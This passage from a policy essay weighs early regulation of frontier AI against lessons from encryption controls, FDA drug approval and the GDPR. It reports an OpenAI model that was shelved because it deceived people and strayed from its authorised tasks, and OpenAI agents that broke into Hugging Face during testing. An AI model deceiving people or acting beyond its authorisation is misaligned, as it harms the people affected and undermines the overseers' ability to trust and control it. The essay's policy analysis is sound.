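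10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years

A data centre with 100,000 such chips would need 29 days. A government can find and restrict a building of that size much more easily than a textbook. But the resulting model is easy to copy. If it has a trillion parameters at one byte each, the file is one terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours.

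Software controls can work on AI models that stay in a data centre. Anthropic switched off two such models within hours in June 2026, which nobody could have done with Philip Zimmermann's encryption program. Controls fail once a model's weights are published, because no rule could retrieve them. A rule could stop an American company from publishing weights, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own.

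Chinese open models also limit what a control on American ones can achieve. If the best open model is six months behind the best American one, restricting the American model keeps its abilities from attackers for at most six months. After that, the restriction mainly inconveniences customers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading American models in hacking tests, but nobody knows how many months that gap represents. Distillation or stolen weights could also shrink it quickly.

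A delay can still be worthwhile. In the 1990s intelligence officials wanted to slow the spread of encryption but did not expect to stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case for using what it calls a "defender's window", in which organisations can find and fix their weaknesses before powerful hacking tools become widespread. That argument supports only a short restriction that lets defenders keep using the model.

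Opponents of an FDA for AI argue that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech is an unconstitutional prior restraint. The dispute over encryption also left this question open, because Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code set no binding precedent for either side.

### Large firms and exemptions

The GDPR was broad but not early, since Google and Facebook already dominated online advertising when it took effect in 2018. It therefore can't show whether broad rules adopted early entrench large firms, though people usually cite it as evidence that they do. The two firms' share did rise afterwards, but the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of that year.

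Drugs better support the claim that regulation hinders competition. AI Now, which favours stricter rules, calls the FDA a clear example. Javorsky concedes that many small drug companies cannot afford the approval process and so depend on large ones for money. She worries that the same could happen in AI, where start-ups already rely on big technology companies for computing power.

The effect of compliance costs depends on which firms have to comply. Suppose compliance costs $5 million. That is 5% of a $100 million training run, so a company that can afford the training can also afford to comply. The cost of computing keeps far more firms out of frontier development than a rule of this kind would. But a start-up with $1 million to spend on a hiring tool could not afford to comply.

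Exemptions can fix this only if they match the risk. The GDPR's exemption from record-keeping for organisations with fewer than 250 employees excused almost none of them. California's thresholds for computing power and revenue do excuse small firms, but they make sense only if small firms don't make dangerous models, which may not remain true. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cheaper training, or improvements to an existing model, could let many small organisations build powerful systems, and that these organisations would be the least able to afford rigorous testing. A small firm that strips the safeguards from an open model could be more dangerous than a large firm that builds its own.

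Putting the duties on the few companies that build the underlying models protects small firms better than exempting them does, but it also makes small firms more dependent on those suppliers. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach.

Large developers sometimes ask for regulation, which makes critics suspicious. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he favored creating an agency to license the most capable AI. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the following year. A company can sincerely want a rule and still prefer the version that costs its competitors most, so its support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

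### Whether anyone can undo the harm

Supporters of early rules stress that some harm is permanent. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky asks how anyone would "recall bytes when something goes wrong". A developer can turn off a model in a data centre, but that will not recover data an attacker has already stolen with its help or affect copies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

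Opponents reasonably reply that delay also does permanent harm. If a model would have helped researchers find a treatment a year earlier, delaying it means that patients die who could have been saved. These losses are as hard to see as the deaths from slow drug approval. But for a given model they grow roughly in proportion to the length of the delay, so a government can limit them by deciding faster. The harm from a catastrophe may have no such limit. That favours a short check before irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, and a lighter check before a company offers the model to a few hundred customers and monitors the results.

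Checking a model only at release may also be too late. AISI's hacking exercise and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face both harmed their victims during testing, so an approval rule that applied only to sales would have prevented neither. OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the goal as a full evidence-based argument about risk, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make such an argument as rigorous for AI.

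### Companies that delay themselves

In the second half of 2026 the leading developers began slowing down, though no law required it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards.

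On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

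Opponents of regulation can fairly say that a company with a reputation to protect held back a bad model on its own. Supporters can reply that OpenAI tightened its rules only after its agents had broken into another company, and that the next developer may be less careful. Neither side knows how the shelved model would have behaved in public, so the company may have withheld a model that was safe enough to release.

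Estimates of how much a future law slows developers should also account for these delays. Suppose a developer would test a model for six weeks anyway and a law requires eight. The law adds two weeks, but a study that counted the whole wait would attribute all eight to the law. Economists had the same difficulty with the 1962 drug law.

By late November the companies were asking for common rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law to slow frontier AI. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate each time a model crosses a new threshold of ability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They also disclosed that OpenAI had lost ground to competitors because of a pause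 in September. Anthropic had delayed training a new model by six weeks. A private agreement to slow down might break competition law, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted in August, which is one reason to require a slowdown by statute.

### Rivals abroad

A national law can make American companies wait for one another but can't make Chinese companies wait. This is the best argument against slowing down alone, and the encryption controls lost much of their purpose when America's allies declined to copy them. European countries also long had weaker drug tests than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe then moved towards the American standard instead of undercutting it. This is probably because patients everywhere want medicines that work, whereas foreign buyers didn't want encryption that American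 police could read. Other countries might copy American safety tests for AI or undercut them. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their files, but a government that wants a hacking tool won't mind that it is dangerous to others.

Javorsky goes further and argues that good regulation helps innovation. American companies made up nearly 59% of the value of the world's biotech sector in 2021, under one of the sector's strictest regulators. People buy medicines partly because they trust the approval behind them. Her opposite example is nuclear power, where poor safety led to accidents and regulators then became so strict that they held back a useful source of energy. An early, moderate rule might prevent the same reaction to AI.

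The biotech figure shows that strict regulation and a strong industry can coexist, but not that one caused the other. The United States also has the world's largest drug market and spends heavily on public research. Javorsky herself reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, though regulation was only one cause of that decline. Her argument is more convincing about particular rules than about regulation in general. A rule can enlarge a market if it helps customers learn which products work, but a rule that makes a company wait for an overworked official only shrinks the market.

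### Rules that outlast several models

The American rule on intrusion software took more than eight years to go from international agreement to a workable text. If a model lasts 10–15 months, six to ten generations of models would pass in that time. Congress renews the FDA's user fees every five years, enough time for four to six generations. On either timetable, a bad AI rule could stay in place long after the models it was written for were gone.

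OpenAI proposes making policy "openly and repeatedly", starting with safeguards most people accept and strengthening them as models improve. Opponents of regulation can reply that governments add rules more readily than they remove them, as when the encryption industry needed most of a decade to get the 40-bit limit lifted. Supporters can point out that if rules come late, organisations will already have built systems that are expensive to change, as Alan Westin warned in 1974.

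An expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider a rule, and letting a regulator adjust the technical thresholds would allow faster changes. But officials who can change a rule quickly can also do so without explaining why, and the secrecy around the June order's voluntary review is a reason to worry about this.

A threshold that stays useful is also hard to find. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and does not capture much of what a model gains by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's figures also came from its own private code, so nobody outside the company could check them.
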